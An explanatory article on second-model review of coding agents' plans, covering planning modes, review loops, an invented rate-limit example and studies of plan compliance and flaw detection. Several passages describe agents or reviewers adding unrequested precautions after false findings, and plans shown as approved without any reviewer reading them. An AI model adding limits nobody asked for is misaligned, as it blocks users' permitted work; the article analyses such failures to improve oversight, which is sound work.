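# Having a second AI model review a coding agent's plan before it is carried out

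## What happens when a second model reviews a plan?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out programming tasks. It reads and edits the files in a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history) and runs commands until the task appears finished. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules and Gemini CLI, and GitHub's Copilot CLI. GitHub describes their usual workflow as a loop in which the agent assesses the task, drafts a plan, writes the code, tests it and tries again if necessary.

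The plan is the agent's written account of what it will change, in what order and on what assumptions. In plan review, another model (the reviewer) criticises the plan before the agent edits any code. At that point, the agent can still revise its approach by changing only a few lines of text.

### Planning mode and who approves the plan

Several of these tools have a planning mode, in which the agent can explore the code but not change it. According to Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, the agent can search the code and read documentation but cannot modify any files except its own plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that Claude Code similarly reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, and that edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan. This block does not apply in sessions where the user has made it possible to skip permission checks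 altogether.

The restriction seemed weaker in December 2025. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), a programmer's account of how the software worked then, found that the file-editing tools remained available in plan mode and that repeated written reminders kept the agent from using them. The plan was a text file with no special structure.

A plan can be very short. Anthropic's *plan mode*, a piece of training material, has a sample plan for a web panel that shows customers the status of their claims. It lists three files to change, three steps, and one risk, which is that another service accepts only 50 requests a second, so the panel must cache that service's answers. The proof that the work is done will be a test file covering four claim states and a screenshot that matches the approved design. A reviewer can check all of this against the repository, but there is no code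 to check yet, and a plan this short leaves a lot of room for mistakes that only appear later.

The user normally approves the plan. In Claude Code, the user can approve the plan and let the agent edit freely, approve it and check each edit, or send it back with comments. An agent working outside planning mode goes straight from planning to editing, so in effect it approves its own plan. In Jules, the user can click to approve, but Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* notes that a timer eventually approves the plan if the user navigates away. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that criticises and refines plans that no person will approve, before they are carried out.

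A log can also show a plan as approved when no person or other model has read it. Claude Code has an experimental feature in which one session leads a team of others. When a team member finishes planning, it asks the lead for approval. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that the software approves this request as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing the plan.

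### The review loop, step by step

Programmers have written their own review loops on top of these tools. One example is *Codex Plan Review (Iterative)*, a "skill" (a text file of instructions that Claude Code loads on request) in which Codex reviews Claude's plan. It works as follows.

1. Claude explores the repository and writes a plan, usually in plan mode. The user then starts the review with a command.
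2. Claude saves the plan to a temporary file and launches Codex with read-only access, so that Codex can consult the code but cannot change it.
3. Codex reviews the plan under five headings: whether it will achieve its stated goals, what could go wrong, which steps are missing, whether a simpler approach exists, and whether it raises security concerns. Codex ends with one of two verdicts, APPROVED or REVISE.
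4. Claude shows the review to the user. If the verdict is REVISE, Claude changes the plan to address each issue and summarises the changes.
5. Claude reopens the same Codex session, so that Codex still has its earlier review in view, and submits the new version with a list of what changed.
6. The loop stops when Codex approves or after five rounds. An approved plan still goes to the user for a final yes. If the rounds run out, Claude lists the unresolved concerns and the user decides whether to go ahead or keep refining.

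Each problem that Codex reports in step 3 is called a finding. Most of the loop passes findings from one model to the other, and small choices in the instructions determine what can go wrong in the process.

The prompt that Claude sends to Codex points only to the plan file, so the "stated goals" are Claude's version of the user's goals. If Claude misunderstood the user, Codex may well approve a sound plan for the wrong task. Adding the user's original request to the prompt would let Codex compare the plan with it.

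The skill requires Claude to address every issue that Codex raises, and Claude may skip a revision only if it contradicts the user's explicit requirements. Claude has no explicit way to reply that a finding is mistaken. *Models should verify each other*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes a protocol that does allow this, though for finished code. The agent must answer each numbered finding exactly once, by making a change, pushing back with evidence, investigating, or acknowledging a minor point. In the slides' example, the reviewer complains that no test covers two client organisations that share a user number. The agent cites an existing test that creates this case and fails on the old code, and the reviewer checks the citation in the next round. If the two still disagree about a serious problem after the last round, a person receives the exact point in dispute.

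That kind of evidence is harder to produce for a plan, because nobody can test code that does not exist yet. The agent has to point to existing code, configuration files or documentation, or try out a small piece of the idea.

If Codex gives no clear verdict but its comments are all positive, Claude treats the plan as approved, which lets the model under review judge whether it has passed. *Second Opinion*, a skill for reviewing code changes from the security company Trail of Bits, is stricter. It counts a missing or failed review as incomplete work, never as a clean result.

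### An invented example: the rate limit

The following case is invented. A company runs an API, an interface to which its customers' programs send requests. The API runs on four servers, and a load balancer spreads the incoming requests among them. A developer asks a coding agent to limit each customer to 100 requests a minute. The agent plans four steps:

1. Add a function that runs on every request, directly after the login check.
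2. Count each customer's requests in the server's memory and reset the counts every minute.
3. Refuse further requests with the standard "too many requests" error once a customer has made 100.
4. Test the limit by sending 101 requests to a test server and checking that it refuses the last one.

The flaw is in step 2. The servers do not share memory, so each keeps its own count and lets through 100 requests a minute. A customer whose requests are spread evenly across the servers can make 400. A limit of *L* on *n* servers becomes a limit of up to *n* × *L*. The test in step 4 will pass anyway, because it uses a single server.

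A useful finding would read roughly like this: "The deployment file starts four servers, so step 2 permits up to 400 requests a minute. Keep a single count in the database that all four servers already use, and run the test against two servers." The agent can confirm the problem by opening one file, and it knows what to change. The specific remedy matters because the easiest fix is a bad one. Lowering the limit on each server to 25 would keep the total at 100, but a customer whose 40 requests all reached one server would have 15 refused while far below the intended limit of 100.

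Suppose the reviewer also reports that requests from people who have not logged in will escape the limit because they carry no customer number. This is a false rejection, a report of a problem that does not exist, because the login check runs first and turns those requests away. An agent that is allowed to disagree will cite the login check and continue, but one told to address every comment may add a second limit based on network addresses. Nobody asked for that limit, and it could lock out a whole office that shares one address.

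A false approval is the opposite mistake, in which the reviewer accepts flawed work. Here the reviewer might read the four steps without opening the deployment file, find them clear and well tested, and approve. It can also happen a round later. Suppose the agent revises the plan to keep the count in the shared database, but each server reads the count, adds one and writes it back as separate operations. Two servers can then both read 99, let a request through and write 100, although the customer has made 101 requests. A reviewer that checks only whether the agent addressed its earlier complaint could easily miss this.

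The plan does not specify whether the load balancer always sends a given customer to the same server. If requests are routed that way, the limit holds at 100 and the original finding, which warned about 400 requests, is a false rejection. That setting may be in a cloud provider's control panel, outside the repository, where neither model can access it. In that case, the reviewer's best option is to ask the developer.

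### Kinds of review

The reviewer can be the same model that wrote the plan. In self-review, the agent checks its plan in the session that produced it, so its context still contains everything that led to the plan, including the assumption that there is only one server. In fresh-session review, the same model checks the plan in a new session without the earlier conversation. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Code team reviews finished code this way. A new Claude session reviews each change, other Claude sessions look for bugs and vote on what they find, and no other company's model is used.

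In cross-model review, a different model reviews the plan, usually one from another model family (a group of models from one developer that share much of their training). GitHub, which offers this feature, argues that a model reviewing its own work has the same training data and blind spots as when it wrote it. This is a plausible reason to expect a benefit, but it needs testing.

Cross-model review usually changes two things at once. When Codex reviews Claude's plan, the reviewer has different training and has not seen Claude's conversation. If Codex catches the four servers, either difference could be the cause, and comparing its review with Claude's review of its own plan would not separate them. Only a comparison with a fresh Claude session isolates the effect of using a different model. A developer can also change the model but keep the conversation, for example by giving Codex the full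 transcript of Claude's session. The UT Austin slides advise against relying on the agent's own account like this, because the agent's diagnosis can anchor the check.

Reviews also differ in how much power they have. An advisory review returns comments that the agent may ignore. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes one such reviewer, a read-only critic that runs on a different model from the main agent. It sorts its findings into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions, but the main agent decides what to do with the feedback, so even a "blocking" issue doesn't stop the plan by itself. Advice can also go to the user instead of the agent. The blog Little Might describes a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs automatically at a set moment, which sends every plan to Codex before the approval prompt appears. The user then reads the plan and the critique together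 before deciding whether to approve the plan.

A gate stops work until the reviewer approves. skills.sh's *cross-model-review*, another community skill for plans, is close to a pure gate. It requires models from two different providers. In its recommended mode, the model that criticised the plan must rewrite it, and the other model then reviews the rewrite. A script tracks open issues and changes the verdict to REVISE if the reviewer approves while a critical or high-severity issue remains open. This mode allows eight rounds by default, after which the user can override the verdict or fix the plan by hand. Few people seem to use the skill (its listing showed one install a week), so it is better evidence of what a gate can look like than of common practice.

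This gate still relies on the main agent to run the script and follow the result. A hook can enforce the check without relying on the agent. Anthropic's *hooks as approval gates* describes hooks that check for a recorded approval, such as one from a release manager, and block the action until it exists.

The Codex loop falls somewhere in between, because Codex's verdict decides whether there is another round but the user makes the final decision. A false rejection there wastes some time and perhaps leads to needless additions to the plan. If a strict gate runs with nobody watching, the same false rejection can stop sound work.

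### How studies measure the result

Because a plan can't be tested directly, researchers usually measure whether review helped by letting the agent carry out the plan, then checking the resulting code with tests hidden from the agent. The pass rate is the share of tasks where the code passes those tests.

The tasks mostly come from public benchmarks. SWE-bench measures whether an agent can resolve real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. SWE-Bench Pro is similar but harder, and GitHub describes its tasks as large, difficult, real-world problems from open-source repositories. Terminal-Bench measures whether an agent can complete practical command-line tasks, such as building software or configuring a server. LiveCodeBench measures how well models solve programming-contest problems, and its makers keep adding recent problems that are less likely to be in models'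 training data.

A pass rate can hide much of what a review did. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks alone and 64 with a reviewer. The reviewer may have produced four fixes (failing results that now pass) and no regressions (passing results that now fail), or ten fixes and six regressions. A team deciding whether to let the reviewer act as a gate would want to know about the six regressions. The tests can also miss a faulty plan. If the hidden tests for the rate limit start only one server, the plan that allows 400 requests a minute counts as a pass.

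## Why review the plan instead of waiting for the code?

The usual argument for reviewing a plan is that later work builds on early decisions. In the rate-limit example, the decision to count requests in each server's memory is one line of the plan. Once the agent has written the code, the counting function and its tests depend on that decision. If the developer then asks for a weekly usage report, the agent may build it on the same per-server counts, and the report will be wrong too. Correcting the decision at that point means finding everything that depends on it.

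The argument for catching mistakes before code is written is much older than coding agents. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) quotes the software writer Steve McConnell as saying that changing one sentence of a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of coding agents, says that an agent without an explicit plan may commit too early to a brittle approach and overlook dependencies. In *Plan mode is dead*, Nadeem (2026) reports from experience that when the design left gaps, agents filled them with their own assumptions, and the misunderstandings spread through several files where they were easy to miss. There is also some evidence, covered under "Can a reviewer tell sound work from flawed work?", that requests built on an unnoticed mistake fail about twice as often.

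Tane (2026), a developer, always approves a written plan before letting Claude write code, and credits this with reducing wasted effort and improving control of the architecture.

The argument for reviewing the plan first assumes that correcting mistakes late takes much more work than correcting them early, and that a better plan leads to better code. Both assumptions are less certain than they sound.

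### Do mistakes cost more to fix later?

Software engineers have long believed that mistakes cost more to fix the later they are found. Widely copied charts show the cost rising 40-fold or even 100-fold before the software reaches its users. Menzies and colleagues looked for the evidence and found that nearly every citation led back to a 1981 book by Barry Boehm or to related work, with data from large systems of the 1970s. They found only nine sources based on real projects, and much of the underlying data was no longer available. One later table cited nine "studies" of these costs, but only one had real project data behind it and four were fictitious examples.

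They then tested the belief on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. For each defect, developers had recorded the phases in which it arose and was removed, and how long the fix took. The table shows some of the results, in minutes per defect. The "slowest tenth" columns give the time that the slowest 10% of fixes exceeded.

| Where developers removed the defect | Design mistakes: median | Design mistakes: slowest tenth | Requirements mistakes: median | Requirements mistakes: slowest tenth |
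|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review of the document itself | 11 | 37 | 13 | 42 |
| Code inspection | 9 | 33 | 13 | 45 |
| Tests of single units | 11 | 41 | 10 | 40 |
| Tests of combined parts | 17 | 75 | 33 | 95 |
| Tests of the whole system | 13 | 40 | 24 | 126 |

Almost none of the differences in the study's data were statistically significant. The exception was mistakes made in project planning, which took a median of 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit tests. So the study found no general delay effect, and nothing close to a 40-fold increase. Fix times varied so widely that it can't rule out a two- or threefold increase for some mistakes. The requirements columns do rise in the last two rows.

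Late fixes may also have been unusually easy in these projects. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method with a lot of early review, and their developers removed 44% of defects before coding began. Most projects were small, with a median of about 4,200 lines of code and two months of work. About a quarter of the defects were simple documentation errors, and the records stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in systems with complex architectures, where some early decisions are too expensive to change.

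A different dataset shows a modest rise in fix time. In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Jones plotted about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project and fitted a curve in which fix time grows with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and finding it. On that curve, a mistake found four phases later takes twice as long to fix as one found one phase later. Jones adds that finding mistakes early also takes effort. People may be unwilling to read a requirements document but happy to try the software, and some mistakes only show up when the parts run together.

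Whether plan review saves time depends on the kind of mistake it catches. Suppose a review takes the developer three minutes, including time spent on false findings, and one review in ten catches a flaw that would otherwise have reached the code. That is 30 minutes of review per flaw caught, so review saves time only if the late fix takes more than 30 minutes longer than the early one. The medians in the table never differ by that much, but for the slowest tenth of requirements mistakes, the difference is 84 minutes. Plan review therefore seems to save time mainly by catching occasional mistakes that take much longer to fix later, at least if these figures from human programmers apply to agents.

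### What if the agent can simply rewrite it?

Findings that mistakes cost more to fix later may not carry over to coding agents, because agents make code easier to rewrite. O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?* quotes an earlier argument by Kent Beck, a pioneer of agile development, that if the cost of change rises slowly, programmers should make decisions as late as possible and build only what they need.

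Some people who build coding agents now more or less wait for the code and review that. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, asked two Anthropic employees which rules of software engineering no longer hold. Thariq Shihipar answered that "rewrites are now good", given a good set of tests. Cat Wu said that the team's newest model could build many features in a single attempt. They were describing their own product, but if an agent can replace a bad rate limiter in ten minutes, letting it build the wrong one and reviewing that may be quicker than reviewing the plan first.

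Fast rewriting helps only once somebody has noticed the mistake, and the planned test for the rate limit would have passed without revealing it. Some consequences also lie outside the code. An agent can rewrite a database migration in minutes, but it can't bring back customer records that the first version deleted, and it can't easily change a public interface that customers' programs already use. A person may also have to read the second version as carefully as the first. The case for early review is therefore strongest for decisions that would be hard to reverse even if writing code took no time or effort.

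### How closely do agents follow a plan?

Correcting a plan does little good if the agent then ignores it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified (a human-checked subset of SWE-bench) and SWE-Bench Pro. The agent ran on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. Its standing instructions gave the same general plan for every task: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch.

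The compliance score runs from 0 to 1 and is the cube root of the product of three measures: the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out, the share that it carried out in the right order, and a measure that falls when the agent does things outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result has carried out two of the four phases, both in order, and done nothing outside the plan. It scores ∛(0.5 × 0.5 × 1), or about 0.63.

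The four models varied a lot in how closely they followed the plan, but all of them fixed fewer bugs without it. The drop was slight for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small and sharp for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least. Every model succeeded more often when the plan was repeated every five steps. Compliance with the plan was 13% lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, although that comparison used only 31 tasks.

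Two of the results should make reviewers cautious. A reviewer may naturally say that a plan is missing a step, but adding a sensible step doesn't always help. When Liu and colleagues also told the agents to run the project's existing tests at the start and the end, none of the four models improved. DeepSeek-V3 did clearly worse, probably because the long test output distracted it from the bug. The plan itself could also cause failures. After the researchers allowed for random variation, each model fixed between 4 and 16 bugs without a plan that it failed to fix with one. In the cases they inspected, the plan required a test that reproduced the bug, and the model wrote a wrong test and then spent the run trying to pass it.

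Leaving one phase out of an otherwise good plan generally did more damage than removing the whole plan, although part of that damage came from DeepSeek-R1 sending badly formatted commands until its runs ended.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera et al., 2026) studied plans that agents wrote for the task at hand, which is closer to what a plan reviewer sees. The researchers gave each plan back to the agent as text and checked whether it carried out all the steps in order, allowing other actions in between. On SWE-bench Verified, only 12–25% of runs did so, depending on the model. The share fell from 13–26% for plans with four or five steps to 4–16% for plans with six or seven. These percentages are rough, because the automatic check agreed only modestly with human judges, who agreed with each other no better.

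Giving the models a plan helped little. DeepSeek-V4 fixed 38.4% of the bugs without a plan and 36.0% with one. Qwen3.6 improved from 17.9% to 22.3%, and Gemma 4 stayed at about 12.6%. The rates were higher, at 44.2%, 33.0% and 29.0% respectively, when software split the task into subgoals and handed them out one by one. That method changes how the whole job is organised, so the gains can't all be attributed to the plan, but they do suggest that a reviewed plan is more useful if something makes the agent follow it.

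Oota and colleagues also had a model grade plans from 0 to 3 and compared the grades with success. The correlation was never stronger than 0.181 in either direction, so the grades explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. They measured this on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, not on code. Most average grades were between 2.4 and 2.9, which is too close together to predict much.

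Even so, this result casts some doubt on plan review, since a reviewer is also a model judging a plan before it is carried out. The quality of a plan may matter little, or the judge may have been unable to recognise a good one.

### How much can a better plan gain?

A coding experiment suggests that plan quality can matter a great deal. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, attempt the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified inside Claude Code. They changed only where its plan came from: the model received no plan, wrote its own plan of up to eight steps, or received one from a stronger model.

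| Source of the plan | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The coder itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The coder's score rose by 5.4 percentage points when it wrote its own plan, and by another 9.6 points, or 48 more tasks solved, when it used Sonnet's plan instead. The one-point difference between the scores with the coder's own plan and with the larger Qwen model's plan is too small to mean much, because a score on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two points.

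Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the gain solely to the quality of the plan. The coder did receive nothing else, but the planner had up to 500 turns to explore the repository before the coder started on its own 100. It could find the faulty function, work out the cause and put both into the plan, so part of the gain may come from a stronger model having done the hardest part of the task.

This experiment had no reviewer. A reviewer usually corrects a plan instead of writing a new one, so 9.6 points probably overestimates what a reviewer as strong as Sonnet could add to this coder's plans. A stronger coder would leave less room for improvement. The strongest model available may not be the best reviewer, since Opus was more capable than Sonnet but its plans worked less well. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's plans may have spelled out more of the steps that a small model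 needs.

The coder did not seem to do worse with a plan in another model's style. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this more widely by pairing many planners and coders on programming-contest problems and single functions. In 27 of 44 pairings, a plan from a different model worked at least as well as the coder's own. With plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 71.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 66.9% when GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the code. This is reassuring for review loops in which the reviewer rewrites the plan, but the problems were small and self-contained, and the researchers had switched off the models' optional reasoning.

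### When planning made the code worse

*Review Beats Planning* (Miller, 2026) reports a much less favourable result from a similar division of labour. It paired a 14-billion-parameter coding model with a 32-billion-parameter general model on HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions. The coding model solved 78.0% alone. Its score fell to 75.6% when the general model first gave it an analysis of the problem, but rose to 87.8% when the general model instead reviewed the finished code and the coding model fixed the problems found. The score reached 90.2% when the coding model could also run the examples in the task description and retry up to three times.

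The larger, general model solved 84.1% of the problems when it wrote the code itself, more than when it advised the smaller model. Review beat that 84.1% by 3.7 points, so the two models together did better than either did alone.

Miller counted 15 problems that the coding model solved alone but failed with a plan, and 14 where the plan helped. These counts seem to refer to the benchmark's original tests, on which the model solved one fewer problem overall with planning. On the stricter tests, it solved four fewer. In seven of the 15 failures, the planner suggested a standard library function and the coder used it without importing it. In five, the approach was right but the coder implemented it incorrectly. In two, the planner raised cases that could not occur, and in one, it corrected a deliberate misspelling in a variable name, which broke the function.

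A coding agent would probably have avoided the largest group of failures, since a missing import produces an error the first time the code runs. The other failures could happen in any project. An overeager plan reviewer might also add unnecessary precautions.

The main result may not extend to large changes. Each HumanEval+ task comes with a detailed description and examples, and the answer is one function. The coder has no other files to read or earlier decisions to respect, so a plan can add little to what it already has. The compounding argument hardly applies when the agent can discard its answer and write another in seconds. Miller also compared advice before coding with review after it. Nobody reviewed the advice, so the experiment can't show whether a second model would have caught the bad suggestions.

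Planning should help more on longer tasks. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests agents on programs that they must keep extending, where an early mistake should do the most damage. Telling GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to plan before coding had mixed results there. The instruction was only a line in a prompt, and no reviewer checked the plans, but the results suggest that asking for a plan isn't enough by itself.

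Miller's review results also depended on how well the task was described. On MBPP+, whose tasks usually have a one-line description and a single test, review raised the score by only 2.3 points, from 67.5% to 69.8%. Miller attributes this to the reviewer having little to check against, so that it has to guess what the user wanted. A plan reviewer often has the same problem, especially if it sees a short plan and not the original request.

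### A plan cannot be run

A code reviewer can settle many disputes by running the program, and some review systems provide a sandbox to run it in. A plan reviewer can only reason from what already exists, and its mistakes may go unnoticed during the exchange.

*Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) gives some evidence that running the code matters. It tested agents that repeatedly improve small programs for graphics processors. Explicit planning without results from earlier runs made the programs less likely to work. Planning based on those results helped, particularly with models that were weaker at reasoning. The study covers a narrow kind of programming, and again the planner had no reviewer.

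Trying out a small piece of a risky plan before the review, such as a counter shared by two servers, can help because it gives the reviewer a real observation to work with for a fraction of the work of the whole change. Mistakes that appear only when the finished parts run together still can't be caught until code review.

### Will planning modes last?

Models need less instruction as they improve, and some developers expect planning modes to disappear. Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny* transcribes an early 2026 interview in which Cherny was asked whether models might soon manage without this kind of explicit prompting. He answered, "Maybe in a month." Traces' *Summary* of the interview reports that he was using plan mode in about 80% of sessions and said the model was learning to enter it without being told. Anthropic still offers the mode, and even if it is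 removed, agents could still plan whenever a task calls for it.

Nadeem built a desktop coding app, Nuanced, around planning. Before coding began, the app discussed each task with the user, settled the open decisions and produced a lasting specification. Users had little interest in the specifications, which were long and tiring to read. The fixed order of steps also hindered users, because people often learn what they want by trying something. Nadeem concludes that plans are becoming obsolete as instructions for the model. Nadeem also thinks that helping people understand what they are building matters more than ever, but that planning modes are the wrong tool for it.

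Some developers get that understanding without a planning mode. Ronacher (2025) never really used Claude Code's planning mode, partly because of its repeated permission prompts. Instead, he has the agent ask clarifying questions while they work out a handoff document together. The result is still a written plan that a person can correct.

Plans remain useful as models improve, mainly because a stronger model can still lack information about what the company wants. It may choose a sound way to limit requests but, if nobody has specified, have no way to determine whether the limit should apply to each customer or to each of the customer's employees. A plan shows that choice to someone who knows the answer. According to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), which examined plan files in open-source projects, a written plan also lets people revise the intended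 work and keep a record of it beside the code. It is not yet known whether such files lead to better software. The study proposes comparing how quickly projects accept changes made with and without a plan, and how often they later undo them.

If plans are still written mainly for people to read, a second model should review them with those readers in mind. Adding ten precautions may make a plan safer for the agent to follow, but it may also make the developer less likely to read it. In the rate limit example, the most useful result might be a single question at the top of the plan asking who counts as a customer.

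## What flaws do reviewers find in plans and design documents?

In the experiment by Oota and colleagues, a model's grades for plans hardly predicted success, perhaps because the model couldn't recognise a good plan. A more direct way to test whether a reviewer notices flaws is to plant known ones in a document and count how many it reports. Most of this research uses design documents, which are usually longer than an agent's plan but, like a plan, describe a change before anyone has coded it.

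In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted flaws in designs from public repositories, including a design for chat commands. In a scripted conversation, the developer and the agent agreed that a pending command would expire after 60 seconds, but the design gave it five minutes. The design also left out their decision to turn off disk writes during tests, and it put the number of events the software emits at ten, although it listed twelve. Anyone can catch the last mistake by counting the list. A reader who hadn't seen the conversation might still ask how the tests avoid writing to disk, but would have no reason to question the five minutes.

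### The Elephant-Goldfish experiment

The names "elephant" and "goldfish" come from Rensin's essay *Elephants, Goldfish and the New Golden Age of Software Engineering* (2026). The elephant is a long session in which a developer and a model discuss a design and write it down. The goldfish is a new session that reads the document with no memory of the discussion. If the goldfish can't understand the plan, the document needs more detail. Google has built a plugin around this method, and its *Introducing the Elephant-Goldfish Model plugin* (2026) reports that thousands of Google employees use the plugin every day. Google argues that the fresh sessions are objective critics because they share no "blind spots" with the designer, but they also don't know what the designer and the developer agreed.

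Farrag measured how much that matters, using 47 design documents from 31 repositories. A model planted nine flaws in each document. It removed three decisions, changed three requirements, and added three flaws visible in the document itself, such as contradictions, wrong facts or missing failure cases. Another session wrote a conversation of about 2,000 words for each document. The conversation included each removed decision and the original version of each changed requirement once, among seven or eight other agreements that the document respected.

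Four reviewers examined each document, each in a fresh session without the repository's code. One Claude Opus reviewer received the document and the conversation, which its prompt presented as its own earlier exchange. The other three received only the document. They were a second Opus reviewer, Google's plugin running on Opus, and the same plugin running on MiMo, a model from a different family. The two reviewers without the plugin examined each document three times, and the two with it examined each document once. Farrag later added a version of the document-only Opus review whose prompt did not list the kinds of flaw to look for.

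Models from three families judged whether each report named each planted flaw. In control tests, they recognised 3,362 of 3,384 genuine matches and wrongly accepted 26 of 2,256 invented flaws. The table shows the share of flaws each reviewer found.

| Reviewer | Omitted decisions | Conflicts with the conversation | Flaws visible in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus with the conversation | 94.8% | 98.3% | 87.5% |
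| Opus, document only | 62.4% | 0.2% | 88.4% |
| Opus, document only, general prompt | 62.9% | 0.2% | 84.4% |
| Google's plugin on Opus | 53.9% | 1.4% | 79.4% |
| Google's plugin on MiMo | 54.6% | 4.3% | 83.0% |
| Gain from the conversation, in points | 32.6 (23.6 to 41.4) | 98.8 (96.2 to 100) | −0.6 (−4.7 to 3.3) |

The last row compares the first two reviewers after a correction for the judges' errors. The ranges are 98.33% confidence intervals, which are wider than the usual 95% intervals because Farrag made three comparisons.

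The 0.2% in the middle column is low by design, because Farrag had discarded any conflict that a reviewer noticed in trial runs without the conversation. It only confirms that the remaining conflicts were invisible in the document, and doesn't measure how often real plans contain them. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that a reviewer almost always notices a broken agreement when it can read the agreement.

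Farrag did not filter the omitted decisions in this way, and many of them left a visible gap. The document-only reviewer found 79 of the 141 omitted decisions in all three runs, 19 in some runs and 43 in none. Repeating the review helped little with the harder ones. When two runs had missed an omission, the remaining run caught it in only 11 of 140 cases, while the reviewer that had the conversation caught it in 121.

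Real planning sessions are often much longer than 2,000 words. For 15 of the documents, Farrag extended the conversation to about 10,000 words, and the reviewer still found 124 of the 135 omissions. But each decision still appeared clearly, and nobody reversed it later. In a real session, the developer may change their mind twice, or a decision may be buried in a command's output.

### Does the conversation mislead the reviewer?

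Farrag's results show little sign that a reviewer who sees the conversation inherits the assumptions behind the plan. That risk is the main argument against showing the reviewer the conversation. Opus found almost as many of the flaws visible in the document with the conversation as without it, and the interval makes a loss of more than about five points unlikely.

However, this was a fairly easy test. The reviewer had not written the design and was only given a prompt that presented the conversation as its own. Farrag also used the conversations as the standard for judging the document, so they were correct by definition. In the rate-limit example, the developer and the agent might have wrongly agreed early on that the API runs on one server. A reviewer reading that exchange could accept the mistake as fact, and the experiment didn't measure how often that would happen.

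The results therefore support giving a fresh reviewer the decisions behind a plan, but they don't show that the agent's own session would review it equally well. Farrag suggests that a short record of decisions might work as well as a full conversation and take less time to read. Such a record could also leave out the agent's reasoning, the part most likely to sway the reviewer, but Farrag did not test this.

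### Do more review stages find more flaws?

Google's plugin reviews a design in several sessions instead of one. One fresh session paraphrases the design, others criticise it from different angles, and a last one checks whether it is ready to implement. The plugin then merges the results into one report. With Opus, this took about nine minutes per document, while the single document-only review took under two. The plugin also found fewer of the planted flaws. Excluding the conflicts that neither could see, its detection rate was 11.2 points lower (95% interval 5.3 to 17.7). An earlier version of the judging procedure gave a smaller overall gap that could have been due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the extra stages didn't help than that they did harm.

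Some flaws seem to have been lost in the merging. The plugin's final reports included 44.9% of the planted flaws, while the final and stage reports together included 52.0%. Part of that increase may be luck, since a longer list is more likely to match a planted flaw by chance. Three separate single reviews together found 54.4% and took less machine time than the plugin, but a developer would have had about 69 findings to read, including duplicates.

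Farrag ran the plugin without access to referenced code or a person to resolve the findings, though the plugin normally allows both. A paraphrase that names no flaw can also be useful, because a developer who reads it may notice that the design describes the wrong system.

The two plugin runs can't show whether a different model family makes a better reviewer, because the MiMo run also used different software. In *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, 2026), designs revised after another family's review scored 0.113 points higher on a five-point scale than designs revised after same-model review. Those scores measure the quality of the revised design, not which flaws the reviewer caught. The section "Is a different model better than a fresh session of the same one?" covers more direct tests.

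Detection rates for planted flaws may also overstate how well reviewers find real ones. Farrag gave the four reviewers 11 further documents, each with a real flaw that its developers had later corrected. The reviewers found 3, 4, 3 and 5 of these flaws. These rates of 27% to 45% are far below the 79% to 88% for planted flaws visible in the document, although the sample is very small and each reviewer reviewed each document only once. The reviewers may also have found other problems in those documents that nobody had recorded.

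### Flaws that experts found in real proposals

*SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real flaws on a larger scale. Many open-source projects require a written proposal, called a request for comments (RFC), before anyone implements a major change. Maintainers and other experts debate the proposal in public. The benchmark uses 58 RFCs from Linux, Kubernetes, Rust, Python, React and two machine-learning projects, vLLM and TVM. On average, each discussion contains 94 comments from 15 reviewers.

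Three models extracted the problems the experts had raised and the changes they had agreed on. One of these models merged and refined the lists, and two researchers then checked every item against the discussion. The final lists contain 904 deficiencies and 822 revisions. An agent receives the original proposal, the project's code and its earlier proposals, all as they stood on the day of submission. It then lists deficiencies and suggests a revision for each.

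Three judge models each compare the agent's list with the experts' list three times. An item counts +1 if the agent matched it, −1 if the agent contradicted it and 0 otherwise, and more important items have more weight. The agent gets neither credit nor a penalty for raising a problem that the experts didn't, because the problem may be real. A score of 1 means that the agent found everything the experts did and agreed with all their solutions.

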